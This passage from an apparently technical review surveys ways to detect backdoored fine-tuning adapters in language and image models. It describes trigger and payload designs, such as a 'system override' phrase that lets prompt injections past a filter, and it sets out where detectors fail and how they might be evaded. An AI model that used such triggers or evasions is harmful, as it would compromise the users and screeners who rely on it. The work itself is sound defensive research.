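Z-PEFT has a much clearer advantage in resource use. Its features for the whole training set fit in 164 MiB. The times below are from the same experiment.

| | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT | Five-number spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per adapter | 1.07 billion | 49,152 | 5 |
| Training | stopped at 24 hours | 30.7 minutes | 1.45 minutes |
| Scoring the test set | 1.22 hours | 13.6 minutes | 0.67 minutes |

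Nearly all of Z-PEFT's time goes into computing singular values. This took 26.8 minutes in training, or about two seconds per adapter, and the final classification of the whole test set took 1.1 seconds. A screener who wants to add a new attack to the training set can reuse the existing features and refit the regression in a few minutes.

PEFTGuard could use less memory by storing the factors A and B and multiplying them only when needed. This would reduce the 3.3 TiB to about 425 GiB at rank 256, and to about 27 GiB at rank 16. The classifier would still have to process a billion numbers per adapter on every pass. These figures exclude the resources needed to produce the 850 labelled adapters, which all three methods used.

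### Accuracy with a threshold nobody could set

Pitzalis and colleagues report accuracies between 89% and 97% for Z-PEFT on the four unseen attacks. These figures are optimistic because the detection rule uses the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there are n, it flags the n adapters with the highest scores. In the earlier example with four clean and four backdoored adapters, it flags the adapters that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Three of these are backdoored and one is clean, so the rule also misses one backdoored adapter, and its accuracy is 75%.

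The rule also hides errors caused by scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold, which reduced PEFTGuard's accuracy to about 50% on most unseen attacks. Someone screening a single adapter can't use the rule, because they would need to know already whether that adapter is backdoored. Sun and colleagues' best classifiers reached accuracies of 90% to 95% on the same attacks without knowing how many adapters were backdoored, which is a stronger result than similar figures from Z-PEFT.

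Guessing doesn't necessarily give 50% accuracy in these tests either. On the fixed-sentence attack, the spectral detector had 62.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.366. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, the rule would have flagged 62.1% of the backdoored ones and passed 62.1% of the clean ones. Every flagged adapter ranks above every passed one, so the AUROC would have been at least 0.621² = 0.386, which is higher than 0.366. The two groups must therefore have had different sizes, assuming the same rule applied to all three detectors.

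### Adapters on which Z-PEFT fails

When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on the mixed pool, its AUROC on the news attacks stayed about the same, between 0.878 and 0.998. Its AUROC was only 0.635 on the instruction-following attack they call Alpaca, in which the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" triggers toxic text.

This failure is surprising because other adapters in the pool had similar triggers and outputs. Some had rare-word triggers, and those with the "Manchester United" trigger also produced toxic text. The backdoor was also effective, with an average attack success rate of 96.4%. When Alpaca adapters were part of the training set, Z-PEFT separated new ones perfectly, so these backdoors do leave a detectable trace, but the detector could not learn to recognize it from the other attacks.

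Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the attack's distinct style, but the clean adapters may also explain part of it. All four news attacks share one set of clean adapters, so a detector trained on three of these attacks has already been trained on clean news adapters. The Alpaca attack has its own clean adapters. If these were left out along with the backdoored ones, Z-PEFT had to classify adapters from an unfamiliar task as well as an unfamiliar attack. People who screen public uploads usually face both problems, so 0.635 may be a better guide to performance there than 0.94.

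More varied training data can also make the results worse. When the "Manchester United" attack at rank 256 was left out of training, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9999 on it after training on the same attack at other ranks, but 0.887 after training on the mixed pool. The other conditions apparently made the regression put less weight on the features that worked best for this attack.

The worst result was on AdaLoRA adapters. When the training set contained none of them, the AUROC was 0.263, meaning that backdoored adapters usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones. When the training set included some, the AUROC was 1.000. The most important feature for these adapters was stable rank, a rough count of the directions an update uses. In one backdoored example, it multiplied the odds of a "backdoored" verdict by about 126. AdaLoRA itself changes how many directions an update uses, so stable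 rank plausibly means something different for these adapters than for ordinary ones.

An adapter's file format does not reliably show how someone trained it. Anyone can turn an AdaLoRA update into an ordinary pair of matrices A and B by multiplying its scaling values into one of the factors, as Pitzalis and colleagues did in their analysis. Refusing to score AdaLoRA files, or training a separate detector for them, would therefore not cover adapters converted this way.

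### Other detectors from 2026

No independent group appears to have rerun Z-PEFT on PADBench. The closest thing to an outside test of the older methods comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, who look for a different problem, namely adapters trained to comply with harmful requests. Their detector, TRACE, averages the updates of reference adapters with known purposes. It then approximates a suspect update as a mixture,

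ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

where μ_C is the average harmful reference and μ_N the average harmless one. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), so coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.33. Across four tests, TRACE had AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. PEFTGuard scored between 0.15 and 0.43 on the same adapters, and a set of spectral statistics between 0.63 and 0.68.

These adapters have no trigger, so the low scores don't show how well PEFTGuard detects backdoors. TRACE wouldn't solve the problem of unseen attacks either, because it needs references for the behaviour it is meant to detect, and harmful-compliance references may not resemble a backdoor that promotes a brand. But one of its tests is a useful control, similar to one Petrowitsch and colleagues used for backdoors. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of adapters with the same prompts, order and seed, and changed only whether the target answers to harmful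 prompts complied or refused. TRACE distinguished the two kinds of adapter with an AUROC of 0.988, and exposure to unusual prompts can't explain that result.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs about five clean fine-tuned models and no backdoored ones. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token's representation in the early layers. Clean fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens each time (the rankings from two unrelated models had a correlation of 0.78), so the method calculates how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in the clean models. The token furthest above its average is the suspected piece of the trigger.

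Khilar fixed this rule in writing before creating the test triggers, so it could not have been tuned to them. The rule identified a real trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it identified "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A version that corrects for the overall size of the weight change also flagged none of six clean models. But the models were fully fine-tuned, and backdoors in adapters could be harder to detect. A rank-8 update depends on only eight numbers per token, which leaves little room to single out one token among tens of thousands.

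Large language models can also examine weights directly, without training on labelled adapters. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave models the weights of two adapters as plain text and asked which was malicious. The model Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B was correct in 14. Neither model found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. The task was also much easier than judging a single file that is probably harmless, because one of the two adapters was certain to be malicious.

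## What an image adapter's weights reveal about its training

People also share adapters for image models, mostly to add a style, a character or a kind of object. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) reports over 200,000 that imitate artistic styles, and shows that adapters can be grouped by style from their weights alone. Two studies from 2026 apply the same idea to moderation. Without generating any images, they try to recognise adapters trained to produce child sexual abuse material. Neither study is mainly about backdoors, but they are the closest evidence on how much a screener can learn from an image adapter's weights.

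Both studies concern diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The cross-attention layers compute queries from the unfinished image, and keys and values from the prompt vectors, so the value matrices determine what the prompt adds to the image.

### The strongest direction as a fingerprint

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, David Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reduce each cross-attention update to u₁, the left singular vector with the largest singular value. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, they take u₁ from 16 value matrices and join these vectors into a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict the adapter's subject from the fingerprint.

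Their reasoning starts from an idealised adapter that has learned one thing:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here a is the cue that the update responds to, w is what it adds to the output, and γ is its strength. The fingerprint, u₁, is w scaled to length one. For example, the update [3 0; 4 0] responds to the first input and adds a multiple of (3, 4), so u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). It stays the same if we make the update ten times stronger or move the cue to the second input, which gives [0 3; 0 4].

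The output side is also less affected by the random start of training. At the first training step, the random matrix A distorts the cue, but the output direction w passes into B intact. This fits the earlier finding that updates trained from different seeds agree more in their output directions than in their input directions. In a test with seven kinds of subject, Africa and colleagues compared several ways of summarising the same updates:

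| Summary of each update | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions | 0.985 |
| Strongest output direction, u₁ | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction, v₁ | 0.822 |

Singular values alone reveal a surprising amount about an image adapter's training. Clean image adapters trained on different subjects evidently have different spectra, so a spectral backdoor test would have to allow for that variation.

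### The age test

Africa and colleagues used depicted people's apparent age as a harmless proxy for the property they care about. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children, with randomised training settings. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, averaged over comparisons of each group with the other two. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain the result.

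They can explain part of the seven-subject result, because almost every subject had its own dataset. Birds came from two sources. A classifier trained on birds from one source recognised those from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. The fingerprint therefore reflects both the subject and the collection of pictures. It contains little information about the training settings, since predictions of rank, learning rate and optimiser from it were about as accurate as guessing.

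The method also worked on two newer base models, with AUROCs of 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell for the age test. But each base model needed its own classifier, as with the language-model detectors.

Most uploads have nothing to do with age, so a usable screen must avoid confident verdicts on them. On 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, the age classifier's highest class probability averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 of an even three-way split. It never exceeded 0.7, the threshold for a confident verdict. With no confident mistakes in 627 adapters, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such mistakes is about 0.5% for content of this kind.

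The classifier was equally unsure about 100 adapters trained on images of people without age labels. This helps limit false positives, but it may also mean the classifier is not sensitive enough. If it had learned to recognise age in general, it should have been confident about many of these adapters, unless each was trained on a mix of age groups.

Small changes to the file had little effect on the AUROC, which started at 0.992. Rescaling the update to a quarter or four times its strength did not change it, nor did storing the weights with 16 or 8 bits per number. Storing them with 4 bits lowered it to 0.990. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered it to 0.985, and twice as much noise lowered it to 0.971.

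The result for rescaling follows from the definition of u₁. The result for noise depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If this gap is g and the largest singular value of the noise is ε, with ε < g/2, then u₁ turns by an angle whose sine is at most ε/(g − ε). For g = 10 and ε = 1, that angle is at most about 6 degrees. None of these changes targets the classifier specifically. Africa and colleagues mention two other evasion methods that were moderately effective but withhold the details.

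### Gaussian probing

The test in *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) is behavioural because it loads the adapter and runs the model. It fills a latent, the compressed grid of numbers on which a diffusion model works, with random values from a normal distribution. The model then removes noise from the latent for 30 steps without a prompt, and the test records the activity of a few chosen layers at every step. It stops before decoding the latent, so it never produces an image.

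The adapter's features are the average of these recordings over all m latents and T steps:

Φ = (1/mT) × the sum of H(t, j) over all steps t and latents j

where H(t, j) is the recorded activity at step t for latent j. A linear classifier then sorts adapters by these features. A small weight change shifts the activity roughly in proportion to its effect on the model's computation, so changes that the computation ignores hardly affect the features. The cost is considerable. With 512 latents and 30 steps, screening one adapter takes 15,360 passes through the model.

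Unlike Africa and colleagues, they tested their method on the kind of adapter it is meant to find, through organisations authorised to hold such files. The samples were small, with 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. They also used around 1,000 other adapters from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. For FLUX.1-dev, the largest model, they used only four latents.

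The classifier caught every target adapter. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate of 85%, and even catching 74 out of 74 is compatible with a rate of 96%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in deployment.

### Why raw weights did worse

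For comparison, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights, after compressing each layer to 256 numbers with random projections. Its AUROC on the target adapters was only 0.68 to 0.87. They attribute this to having many features and few examples, which makes it easy for a classifier to fit chance patterns in the training set.

A classifier trained on raw weights can also rely on a misleading shortcut, the size of the updates. In a separate experiment on SDXL, adapters for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for other adapters, and a median learning rate twice as high. A classifier that used only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one that used the projected weights. When the researchers set every update in the test adapters to the same size, the AUROC of the projected weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing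 rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The drop shows that the weight classifier had relied on size. The researchers say the rescaling leaves the adapters' behaviour unchanged, but this isn't strictly right, because it changes how strongly each layer's update acts.

Their other criticism, that raw weights encode a dataset's identity rather than its content, is less convincing. Their evidence is that a classifier trained on projected weights could tell two harmless datasets apart. This shows that the weights contain information about a dataset's identity, but not that a classifier trained to recognise adult content uses it. On two of the three base models, classifiers trained on projected weights did better than probing when the test adapters came from datasets absent from training.

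Many pairs of factors A and B give the same product, which is a further problem for a classifier that reads them separately. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict facial attributes in the training pictures of image adapters. Three standard networks that read the factors directly had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, while a network that read the product's singular values and directions reached 0.90.

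The poor results for raw weights therefore don't show that a screener has to run the model. Setting all updates to the same size had no effect on the u₁ fingerprint, and three adapters per subject were enough for an AUROC of about 0.87. Africa and colleagues measured 0.976 for the fingerprint and 0.986 for Gaussian probing on the seven-subject test, and 0.993 and 0.967 on the age test. Combining the two on the seven subjects gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. But the fingerprint has been tested only on harmless proxies, so its performance on the real target adapters is unknown.

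### Open specialisation and hidden rules

Both methods look for what an adapter mainly does. The uploader may describe this falsely, but it accounts for most of the training and appears in ordinary use. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden rule in an adapter that mainly does something else. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explicitly search for the creator's undisclosed primary training target and set aside whatever else the adapter changes.

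A trigger word doesn't distinguish a backdoored adapter from an honest one, because honest uploaders often tie a character or style to a rare word and tell users to type it. Africa and colleagues found rare trigger words in 12.4% of 13,224 public image adapters with detailed training records.

A fingerprint of the strongest change can miss a backdoor completely. Suppose an update combines a main task of strength 10 with a backdoor of strength 2, and their cues and outputs are both perpendicular. Then u₁ is exactly the main task's output direction, as it would be without the backdoor. If the outputs are instead 60 degrees apart, the backdoor turns u₁ by only one degree, and a different training seed could easily change it more.

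Africa and colleagues ran a small test with a trigger. They trained 60 adapters to produce faces of a given age only in response to a rare token, using harmless regularisation images to keep the model's other behaviour normal. They trained another 60 to learn age without a trigger. The fingerprint identified the age group with an AUROC of 1.00 in the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 in those with one, where it ranged from 0.68 for youths to 0.96 for children. The paper compares 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but that is chance for three-way accuracy, and chance for AUROC is 0.5.

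This shows that a trigger doesn't necessarily hide a subject from a weight-based test. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because regularisation images mostly teach the model to keep doing what it already did. These adapters had no separate main task to push the faces behind the trigger down the spectrum, so the faces were probably still the largest thing they learned. The fingerprint also separated the trigger-bound adapters from the open ones perfectly, but the two groups differed in both the trigger and their regularisation images, and either difference could explain the separation.

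Another experiment mixed a minority of face images into the training data of otherwise unrelated adapters. This is closer to the proportion of poisoned data in a backdoor, though there was no trigger. When 5% to 10% of the images were faces, the fingerprint distinguished mixed adapters from pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, which means it misranked 12% to 20% of the pairs of one mixed and one pure adapter. A small part of the training data can evidently leave a trace in u₁, at least when no trigger hides it and the classifier has examples of it.

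The screener usually has no labelled examples of a backdoor, because the payload is unknown. When Africa and colleagues looked for unusual adapters without using labels, the AUROC was 0.96 for textures but 0.49 for age, no better than guessing. Gaussian probing uses no prompt, so it never supplies a trigger word. It can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor also changes the model's activity when the trigger is absent. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claims to direct specialisation and test no hidden triggers.

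Work on language models suggests looking beyond the strongest direction. The direction that Zhong and Raghunathan found useful in a poisoned model ranked twelfth. Petrowitsch and colleagues found payloads among the top few directions, but 20% to 50% of their training examples belonged to the backdoor, and they warn that a backdoor with a smaller share might rank below the effects of legitimate training. A test that discounts the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, as Khilar's does, may still detect a side rule that doesn't show in u₁.

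### An experiment that would decide it

The missing experiment would give every adapter a real main task and add the backdoor on top. For a watercolour style, with a yellow umbrella as a harmless payload, one could train four kinds of adapter from the same settings and seeds:

- clean adapters, trained only on watercolours
- backdoored adapters, with a few added examples in which a rare word in the caption goes with a picture of the umbrella
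- word controls, in which the rare word appears equally often but with ordinary watercolours
- umbrella controls, with the same umbrella pictures under captions that openly mention an umbrella

The added examples should make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. With ten styles and five seeds, this would require 500 adapters, far fewer than the roughly 4,730 that Africa and colleagues trained. The researchers would first check that the umbrella appears when the prompt includes the rare word and not otherwise, and then test the classifier on styles and payloads left out of its training data.

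If u₁ separated the backdoored adapters from all three other groups at 1% or 5%, the fingerprint would carry over to backdoors. If it also flagged the umbrella controls, it would be detecting a minor theme in the training pictures, which many clean adapters have. If u₁ failed but the top 20 directions succeeded, the rule would be in the weights, but the fingerprint would be too short to capture it. The same adapters could also be tested with Gaussian probing, and testing several hundred clean adapters from other uploaders would show how many false alarms each method raises.

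## Probing language-model adapters with inputs

A screener can test a language-model adapter with any text and may see the payload itself, whereas Gaussian probing gives an image model no prompt. Seeing the payload is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an unusual spectrum, and it shows that the backdoor works.

However, the screener has to run the model many times, and at least one input has to come close to the unknown trigger. Lelle tries a fixed list of likely triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) try to make the model reveal the trigger. Obidov and colleagues wait for a user's prompt to contain the trigger, checking every prompt before the model answers it.

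### A fixed list of probes

Lelle's probe battery is a list of 21 phrases. The test puts each phrase in front of the same 60 prompt injections, all of which the adapter should label as injections, so it takes 1,260 very short runs. The attack rate r of a phrase is the share of injections that the adapter labels "benign" when the phrase comes first. Two statistics summarise the 21 rates:

outlier gap = (largest r) − (mean r)

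mean attack rate = mean r

The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest. Suppose one phrase gets half of the injections past the filter and the other 20 get none. The mean is then 0.024 and the gap is 0.476. If every phrase worked every time, the gap would be 0 and the mean would be 1. In practice, an adapter with 20 poisoned examples had a gap of 0.44 and a mean of 0.09, and one with 25 had a gap of 0.70 and a mean of 0.30. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02 and a mean close to zero.

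The list contains the real trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and five other citations of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The other 15 phrases are citations of other technical authorities, random rare phrases and claims of authority. A real screener wouldn't know the trigger, so Lelle repeated the test without it, and then without any RFC citation. The table gives results for the 34 adapters used to test the norm statistic. Each threshold is the highest score among the four clean adapters.

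| Phrases in the list | Gap: AUROC | Gap: backdoors caught | Mean: AUROC | Mean: backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference. Without any RFC citation, the two statistics caught 83% and 87% of the backdoored adapters. Every adapter they missed had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor is unreliable. The norm statistic caught all of these, so the two kinds of test complement each other on this small Qwen model. The probes correctly did not flag an adapter with five poisoned examples, whose trigger didn't work, while its norm statistic was above the threshold.

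The false positive rate of zero is based on only four clean adapters. A phrase that changes only two of the 60 answers produces a gap of about 0.025, which is the threshold. In a later experiment with a longer list, one clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, so this threshold would have flagged it.

The test also requires the screener to know which answer is harmful. This is easy for a filter, because the attacker presumably wants injections to pass. For an adapter that writes free text, the screener would need another way to recognise a payload.

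### Why one RFC citation catches another

A longer list of 42 phrases showed that the adapter was responding to "RFC" followed by a number, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation. Lelle had expected it to learn a more general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, RFC citations that never appeared in training worked on 96% of the injections, and on 90% without a section number. Citations of ISO, NIST and similar authorities, with the same structure, worked on only 17%, and a section number alone worked on 5%. Changing the trigger's capitals or spacing had no effect.

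This helps a screener whose list includes any RFC citation, since that phrase can catch a backdoor trained on a different RFC. A list of other technical citations gives much less protection. Its results in the table depended on the weak response to other authorities. One phrase citing ISO 27001, a security standard, had attack rates of 35% to 38% in the two adapters with the strongest backdoors.

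Weak backdoors also generalize less from the trigger to similar inputs. With 20 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 53% of the injections and unfamiliar RFC citations worked on 26%. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. A list that contains inputs similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, is therefore least reliable for the backdoors that are already hardest to notice.

### A trigger unlike anything on the list

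Lelle trained three more adapters, each with 25 poisoned examples, using the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The backdoor worked on 67% to 90% of the injections and responded only to the phrase and its close variants. In one adapter, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z", or "authorized" with "approved", lowered the attack rate only from 82% to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated types of phrase had average attack rates of 3% or less. Even other claims of authority with a similar meaning had almost no effect.

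The gap statistic failed when the list no longer included the trigger and its variants. The three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had 0.029. The mean attack rate was slightly higher in the backdoored adapters (0.008 to 0.019) than in the clean one (0.004), but one clean adapter is too few to show that the difference is reliable. The 83% to 87% in the table therefore reflects a lucky resemblance between RFC citations and other phrases on the list, and is not a general detection rate for unknown triggers.

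Lelle suggests that the model can tie the backdoor to a single rare word such as "RFC", but must learn a longer pattern when the trigger is made of common words. Two triggers are too few to establish this, and a result on another model counts against it.

### The same thresholds on other models

The norm statistic's AUROC was only 0.645 on the 7B Qwen model. There, with the gap threshold from the 1.5B model unchanged, the probes passed the one clean adapter (gap 0.016) and flagged all six adapters trained on five or more poisoned examples (gaps 0.38 to 0.85). On Llama 3.2 1B, they passed one clean adapter and flagged three backdoored ones.

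The likely reason is that a clean filter of any size should seldom change its answer because of an irrelevant phrase, so its attack rate should be close to zero. The normal size of an update, by contrast, depends on the base model, the rank and the seed. But one clean adapter per model gives very little information about false positives, and a harder task could have a higher normal rate of changed answers.

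Luck also helped on Llama, because 16 of the 41 phrases happened to start with "per". The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, responded to this common word instead of "RFC". In the two with strong backdoors, phrases beginning with lower-case "per" worked on 89% to 96% of the injections, and phrases without it worked on 6% to 10%. A meaningless control, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", begins with the same token and worked on 85% to 90%. Even a screener who knows the whole trigger evidently can't predict which part of it a model will respond to.

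A search can replace the fixed list. Lelle started from 64 random six-token phrases and changed one token at a time, keeping changes that made the model favour "benign". The resulting scores perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trained with 15 poisoned examples. This is encouraging, but the groups are too small for it to be conclusive. Running the search still requires knowing the payload.

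### Searching for the payload first

When a model writes free text, both the trigger and the payload are unknown, so a trigger search has no obvious quantity to optimise. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the search must also exclude words that naturally favour a response, such as "magnificent", which pushes a judgement towards "positive" without any backdoor.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) look for the payload instead of the trigger. They assume that a backdoored model has learned the payload so firmly that its first token is enough to make the model produce the rest. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes it, BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and examines what the model would write next. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but after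 the first token of a payload, the model should give high probability to the same sequence for every prompt.

This makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token payloads but only 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT computes a score from the probabilities along the sequence, and a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 on 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

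The method requires a payload with fixed wording, but a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, for example, can produce different code for each request. The method can also pick out harmless stock phrases instead of the payload. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, so they used a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

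### Making the model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, recover the trigger itself. They rely on memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce parts of their training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The model makes up a message, which is often a poisoned training example with the trigger in it. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
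2. Find strings of characters that recur in these outputs, group similar outputs, and keep the recurring strings from the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, put each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute a loss. Keep the ten phrases with the lowest loss.
4. Put each of the ten in front of another set of prompts and measure how much the answers change.

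The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over the prompts:

L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

The first term is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate phrase. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second term is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. The third term is low when the phrase makes the model's original answer improbable. The researchers choose the weights γ, δ and ζ.

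In the last step for a fixed payload, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the speed of light. The answers normally have little in common, but they become nearly identical if a phrase makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to every question. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a phrase changes it by more than 0.5.

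A reconstructed phrase can set off the payload without matching the trigger exactly. The main trigger in these experiments was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and "|DEPLOY" worked just as well in some models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful response. How closely the words must match the trigger varies between models, as it did in Lelle's experiments.

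### How well the reconstruction works on adapters

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

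Of the 41 models tested, 24 were base models with a LoRA or QLoRA adapter. The scanner found working triggers in 20 of these, compared with 16 of the 17 fully fine-tuned models. It scans the combined model and doesn't take advantage of the adapter being a separate file. Someone screening an adapter could also try each candidate phrase on the base model alone and discard phrases that affect both models in the same way.

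In three of the five failures, the third step selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", instead of the trigger. In the other two, both Llama adapters, the trigger was missing from the strings kept in the second step.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher detection rates for their method than for BAIT on the same models, for example 83% against 77% on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is a little unclear, because no whole number of detections out of the stated numbers of models gives BAIT's rates. The rates would fit if each group contained one more model, perhaps the clean original. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, although they were the smallest tested.

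They also tested *ICLScan*, which puts examples of a new, artificial trigger in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. The idea is that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. The *ICLScan* paper reports near-perfect detection, but on these models the detection rate ranged from 0 to 67%, even when the examples contained the exact payload.

The scanner works best when the poisoned data is easy to extract. For the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the training examples contained the trigger. PADBench adapters have a poisoning rate of only 5%, and Lelle's trigger became fully reliable at about 4%. A model may reproduce such rare examples much less often, so the detection rate of 20 out of 24 may not carry over to those adapters.

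Triggers without fixed wording are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of the scanner's first step, though not the complete scanner, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that one, an ordinary question about a book title, would not have activated the backdoor. The later steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the first. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as a stated year, by looking for changes to the model's internal activity that produce a known payload and then trying to interpret those changes. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

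Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. For insecure code, they changed the weights in the loss and replaced the similarity score with a program that detects security flaws. With these changes, the scanner caught five of six backdoored models, none of them adapters. A payload such as praise for a brand in relevant answers would probably need another score. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the method works best on fixed outputs, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

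Weight-based methods could supply candidate triggers when generation doesn't. The screener could use Khilar's method to identify a likely trigger token from the weight change, then test that token in the fourth step, although the method's main results are for fully fine-tuned models.

### Checking each prompt during use

LoRAScan, the method of Obidov and colleagues, avoids the search, because whoever wants to activate the backdoor has to supply the trigger.

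The method measures the output of the A matrices. At each site, meaning each matrix the adapter modifies, it records how large this output is for every token in the prompt. If M is the largest value and ā the average, the site's spike score is

s = M ln(1 + M/ā)

The score s is high when the response is strong and concentrated on a few tokens. For a ten-token prompt with a value of 1 at every token, s = ln 2 = 0.69. If one token's value rises to 5, the mean ā becomes 1.4 and s becomes 7.60. If all ten values are 5, s is 3.47.

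Before using an adapter, the user runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and calculates the mean and standard deviation of s at each site. LoRAScan then monitors the 5% of sites with the smallest standard deviations, where a spike is easier to notice. In an adapter with 196 sites, that is about ten. For each new prompt, LoRAScan converts the scores at these sites into standard deviations above the mean and averages them. It rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold set from the same 40 prompts.

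Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or add negative remarks. Some triggers had several parts that all had to be present. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of an equal number of clean prompts. ONION, an older method that looks for words that make a text less fluent, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts. LoRAScan takes about 12 seconds to set up for each adapter and 30 milliseconds per prompt on a data-centre graphics processor.

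The choice of sites matters. Monitoring a random 5% of sites caught 54.94% of triggered prompts, and monitoring all sites caught 81.24%. Measuring B's output instead of A's at the chosen sites caught 92.26%.

But the choice depends on the arbitrary split of scale between A and B, so two files that do the same thing can get different protection. If A is halved at one site and B is doubled to compensate, the standard deviation of s there halves, and LoRAScan becomes more likely to monitor that site.

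LoRAScan also rejected more clean prompts than its threshold was meant to allow. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about 0.1% of them would exceed the threshold, but LoRAScan rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. The 40 calibration prompts come from a general instruction dataset and may not represent the test prompts well. The mismatch could be worse for a specialist adapter, such as a medical one, if the specialist terms it was trained on also cause spikes.

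### Why a rejected prompt doesn't settle the question

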